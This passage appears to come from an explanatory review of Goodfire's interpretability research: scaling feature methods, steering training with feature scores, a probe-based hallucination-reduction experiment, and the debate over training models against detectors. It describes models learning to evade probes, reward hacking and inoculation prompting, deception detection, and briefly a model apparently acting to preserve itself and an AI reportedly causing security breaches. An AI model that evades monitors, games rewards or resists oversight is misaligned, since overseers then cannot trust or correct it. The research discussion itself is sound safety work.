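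*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) comes closer to McGrath's picture of nodes and edges. It decomposes activations and weights jointly and ties each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. Many different sets of pieces can add up to the same matrix, and these ties narrow the choice. The method also learns from each matrix locally, and the paper demonstrates it on Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times the size of the one in the VPD study. A local objective is easier to scale, but on its own it is weaker than VPD's requirement that the model's final output be preserved.

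### Whether interpretability can scale to frontier models

McGrath thinks it can, but not with the methods he had in 2025. He said that year that a million-dollar training run would not be worthwhile, because the field was short of algorithms rather than computing power. It had no equivalent of the transformer, the design that let language models improve so reliably with scale. He suspected that finding one would take more patient observation of what models do. The ring is an example of why money alone might not help, since a larger SAE would only divide it into finer patches.

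McGrath treated access to very large models as an engineering problem that is hard to solve at first but fairly easy to manage afterwards. In February 2026 Goodfire published an account of collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, so that obstacle has at least become smaller, though collecting activations is only the first step in explaining them.

Google DeepMind released a large public collection of SAEs in 2024. The following year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes, which need little compute, did better. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being.

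Other tests reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tried SAEs on tasks such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods then achieved similar results. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. This is awkward for part of McGrath's programme, because better reconstruction was one of his main ways to close the gap between the model and its approximation.

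The tests mostly concern properties that researchers already know how to label, which are what probes are designed to detect. Goodfire later trained a probe to detect hallucinations. McGrath and Balsam value SAEs more for finding things that nobody thought to look for, and Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that SAEs help with other tasks. But if a simple method can do the tasks that once seemed to demonstrate the value of SAEs, SAEs' success at those tasks is weaker evidence that their features are real units of the model.

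McGrath and DeepMind therefore partly agreed about SAEs, but DeepMind moved effort away from them, while McGrath wanted to keep using them and look for something better. In his February 2026 essay for Goodfire, he named manifolds, weights and circuits as the places to look, and described understanding circuits as something "the field is only beginning to succeed at". The results since then fit that description. The strictest decomposition of a whole language model covers 67 million parameters, and the joint method has reached 8 billion, still far below the size of a frontier model.

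## Using interpretability to watch and steer training

Developers mostly find out what a model has learned after training it. They choose the data and the objective, train the model, test it, adjust the setup and train again. In his February 2026 essay for Goodfire, McGrath compared this to an open-loop control system, which doesn't measure its results while it runs. A heater on a timer is open-loop, while a thermostat is closed-loop because it responds to the room's temperature. Each training step does respond to the model's error, but a model can lower its error on an example in many ways, and the error alone doesn't show which one the model is learning.

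A feedback controller needs a way to observe and a way to act. In intentional design, McGrath's plan for steering training, interpretability would be the way to observe. Nobody could check every example by hand, so he imagines a language model checking them, guided by a written description of how the finished model should behave. He calls this "giving gradient descent a choice".

He thinks the choice matters because a model learns more from any text than its author intended. His most serious example is emergent misalignment, where a model trained on something narrow, such as bad code, starts to behave badly in general. Developers now try to anticipate such side effects and dilute them with large and varied datasets. That is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training material as it goes.

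### What a pirate teaches a model

McGrath's example is a text in which the model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve its arithmetic and also make it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, he scores each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary:

score = average over all tokens of [ f × (d · g) ]

Here f is how active the feature is at a token, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient at that point in the residual stream, taken as the direction that would lower the model's error. The dot product d · g is large when g points along d.

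Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text has two tokens. An arithmetic feature has an activation of 2 at the first token, where d · g is 0.3, and is inactive at the second, so its score is (2 × 0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. A pirate feature has activations of 1 and 3 at the two tokens, where d · g is 0.2 and 0.4, so its score is (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. This text would push the model harder towards pirate speech than towards arithmetic.

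In McGrath's real example, the list also included encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So", which nobody had set out to teach. If a user complains about the pirate talk, a language model can match the complaint to the labels of the pirate features, and a suitable algorithm can leave those changes out or even reverse them. A written complaint carries far more information than the single number that reinforcement learning normally uses. McGrath admitted that this toy problem has other solutions, such as training on pairs of answers with and without pirate speech, but his method works on one example at a time and needs no extra data.

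The score has several limitations. It is zero for any feature that is inactive throughout the text, even when the gradient points directly along that feature's direction. It also describes how the activations should move, whereas training changes the weights. And it covers only features in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. McGrath called the method "somewhat hacky" and said that researchers had paid little attention to interpreting gradients.

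The meaning of a model's components can also change as it trains, which would make their labels out of date. McGrath therefore wants to start with post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, when most of its concepts are already in place. Using interpretability during training can add substantial computation. But he told The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026 that if a model could learn from one example what now takes a hundred, developers could use a hundred times as much computation on each example without increasing the total.

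### Why deleting the unwanted part fails

Once the pirate direction is known, the obvious step is to subtract it from the gradient. If d has length 1, the corrected gradient is

g − (g · d) d

which has no component along d. McGrath says this works very poorly. The text is still full of pirate speech, so a model that expects pirate speech still predicts it better, and every new example pushes the same way. Many parts of the network can support that behaviour. If researchers block it at one layer, training will build it at a later one.

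He calls this fighting backpropagation, after the procedure that works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change. The alternative is to change the situation so that training no longer favours the unwanted lesson. His example is inoculation prompting. Researchers have used it against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task to score well without doing what the developer wanted. The prompt tells the model that cheating is allowed, so a model that cheats is still following instructions, and training has much less to change in its general character. If the prompt forbade cheating and the model earned a reward for it anyway, training would teach it to cheat in defiance of instructions.

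Balsam gave the related example of positive preventative steering, in which researchers turn up an unwanted trait during training so that training doesn't build it into the weights. Both methods are still open-loop, meaning that they don't adjust to what the model is learning. An inoculation prompt about cheating doesn't help with an example that teaches flattery, so somebody has to foresee each problem. McGrath wants to combine these methods with monitoring based on the feature scores.

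In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argues that such an intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can only do well by getting around it. If the model could do equally well by learning something acceptable, the intervention only has to make the bad solution harder to reach than the good one. On this view, deletion fails in the pirate case because the model has no good way to predict pirate text without expecting pirate speech.

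McGrath wrote that algorithms exist which can keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate, but neither the essay nor the interview describes Goodfire's own. He gave a commercial reason for holding back, and also said that the research might turn out to be dangerous, in which case a company that had published everything except the last step would have no "line of retreat". Both reasons are understandable, but outsiders cannot check the central technical claim without those details.

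### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first published proof of concept steers training more simply, without taking gradients apart. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues, including McGrath, tried to reduce hallucinations (false statements of fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. They used about 20,000 questions that invite long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to label each one as supported or not.

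The team then trained probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini. One probe locates claims and another estimates how likely each is to be false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores feed into the reward for reinforcement learning. The reward also depends on whether the text is legible and on topic, so gibberish that happened to score well on a probe would get little reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had judged every attempt.

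The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text written by the model in training. That model therefore could not raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It had to write something that the frozen copy represented as a good correction, and the only feedback it got was a score.

With 32 attempts at each correction and the probes choosing among them, the full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model:

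| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections in the answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections fixed or withdrew the false claims themselves | 13 |

McGrath suggested that the middle figure is large because an early mistake no longer leads to others, and because a model that has just seen itself check a claim tends to be more careful. But most of that benefit comes from intervening while the model answers. Even the untrained Gemma reached a reduction of roughly 31% when it was given the same monitor and had corrections inserted as it wrote. The smallest part of the total comes from the change in the model's unaided behaviour, which is closest to what intentional design is meant to achieve.

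The side effects were small. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become evasive. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

After training, the reward probes chose good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, although the team made this comparison on only one training run. About 85% of the monitor's alarms were correct, but it caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those the monitor caught. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic error it made would affect both, though the team checked samples by hand.

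McGrath said he was surprised by how well it had gone. When the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it learned to evade the probe. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change this.

### Training against the detector

Many people in AI safety think nobody should train models this way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes two statements of the objection in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". If training penalises whatever a detector flags, it rewards good behaviour and also bad behaviour that the detector misses. The detector could then stop flagging a problem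 that remained, and the developer would have spoiled the tool that might have revealed it. Experiments, including those in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), have shown that training against a detector can produce models that evade it.

McGrath accepts that the crudest version, in which the gradient passes through the probe, is bound to fail. But he argues that whether a model learns to evade the probe depends on the setup, and that in the hallucination experiment changing the behaviour was evidently easier than hiding it. He doesn't claim that this holds in general.

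The experiment was also an unusually favourable case, because Prasad and colleagues could check the probes against Gemini and the web and would have noticed if the probes had become inaccurate. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model is being deceptive, which is why a deception detector would be so valuable. Balsam advised against using the current methods to make a model less deceptive, and said there might be traits for which nobody should ever use them.

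Byrnes agrees with the critics about straightforward training of language models. He defends a different design, inspired by the brain, in which a system keeps its beliefs separate from its desires. The detector would read the beliefs, and the reward would change only the desires, so training would not directly push the beliefs into a form the detector can't read. He later added that if the system happened upon a deception the detector missed, the reward would still reinforce it. A frozen probe has the same weakness, because any false correction it scores highly earns a reward.

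### Separate tools for training and testing

The critics want interpretability to serve as a test set, meaning a check that played no part in training. McGrath proposes keeping such a check by using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition, because they have to run constantly. A developer has to examine the finished model thoroughly only once, so it can use slower and more expressive tools. For this, he suggests activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that carry out long investigations.

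He concedes that the separation may be incomplete. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, so they might all fail on a model that came to violate it. He has more hope for activation oracles because they can in principle read a wider range of representations. But he describes every solution to the problem as hypothetical, and the hallucination experiment could not show whether a separate tool would expose evasion, because the team saw no evasion.

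Nanda agrees with McGrath that the research should be done. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse target than outputs is an empirical question. Interpretability also includes many techniques, so one kind of probe could break while others still work. He worries more about repeatedly retraining the probe as the model trains, which could eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

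One critic replied to Nanda that a developer who trains on a model's outputs can still inspect its written reasoning and then its internals, but a developer who trains on the internals has nothing left to check. The same critic expected AI companies to adopt any useful method until somebody proved it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Another commenter suspected that reinforcement learning might be worse than passing the gradient through a probe, because the evasion it teaches might work against more probes. Nanda replied that researchers should find out.

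McGrath's conditions for using these methods are stricter than his critics had assumed. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a February 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would endorse them in something as risky as a frontier training run only after a strong solution to the train/test problem. One critic called this a substantial update. In March he summarized his principle as "first, do no harm". He did not want to disrupt Anthropic's plan to use interpretability as a test set. Before the methods were used on any frontier model, he would want serious auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it, to show that auditors could still find flaws at least as well as before.

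### Monitoring and auditing

McGrath considers monitoring and auditing better understood and less risky than intentional design. On LessWrong he described monitoring a model while it runs as "almost certainly benign" and said Goodfire had good probes for it. Balsam pointed out that Goodfire sells such safeguards, so it would damage its own business if its training methods made models harder to monitor.

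Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives an example of what auditing might add. OpenAI once released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, although expert testers had said beforehand that its behaviour felt "off". The paper suggests that better tools might have let the testers trace that impression to specific changes inside the model. Nobody has shown that the tools of the time would have found the cause.

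Nanda is more doubtful about the hardest cases. He argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably detect deception, and in his 2026 defence of Goodfire's line of research he wrote, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." He regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety reports as experimental, and thinks Anthropic's conclusions do not depend on it. His team had already adopted his preference for pragmatic uses as its strategy, as he and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

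Auditing can still be useful without certainty. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, Nanda mentioned a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. His team investigated and concluded that the model was just very confused.

If McGrath is right to doubt that interpretability is a dependable check yet, developers have less to lose by training on it. But his plan relies on a dependable check at the end, and he expects much of that check to come from interpretability agents that don't yet exist in the form he needs.

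### Superintelligence and the leading AI companies

Some critics also worry that intentional design could speed up the development of superintelligence. McGrath wrote in the essay that he does not want to create it through self-improving AI and that Goodfire is not trying to. The company aims to learn from models that already exceed people in one scientific field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He said this doesn't require a general superintelligence.

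On LessWrong, a critic asked how that fitted with selling to the leading AI companies, which openly say they are aiming for superintelligence. McGrath thought they were highly unlikely to be major customers, because there are very few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and they could easily develop the methods themselves once they knew about them. He also said that intentional design was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits, which the critic doubted.

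But he would not rule out selling these companies monitoring tools or modest alignment techniques, because a method that worked would be useless unless somebody used it on the models that mattered. The critic also distrusted Goodfire because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. McGrath replied that its default paperwork no longer included them, and accepted that he would lose some trust over this for now.

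The critic expected a leading company to buy Goodfire eventually, whatever Goodfire's plans. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered doing so. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's interest apparently arose from a need to diagnose failures, which McGrath considers the safest use of interpretability. But a buyer would also acquire Goodfire's training methods, and McGrath's statement about superintelligence covers only Goodfire's own aims.
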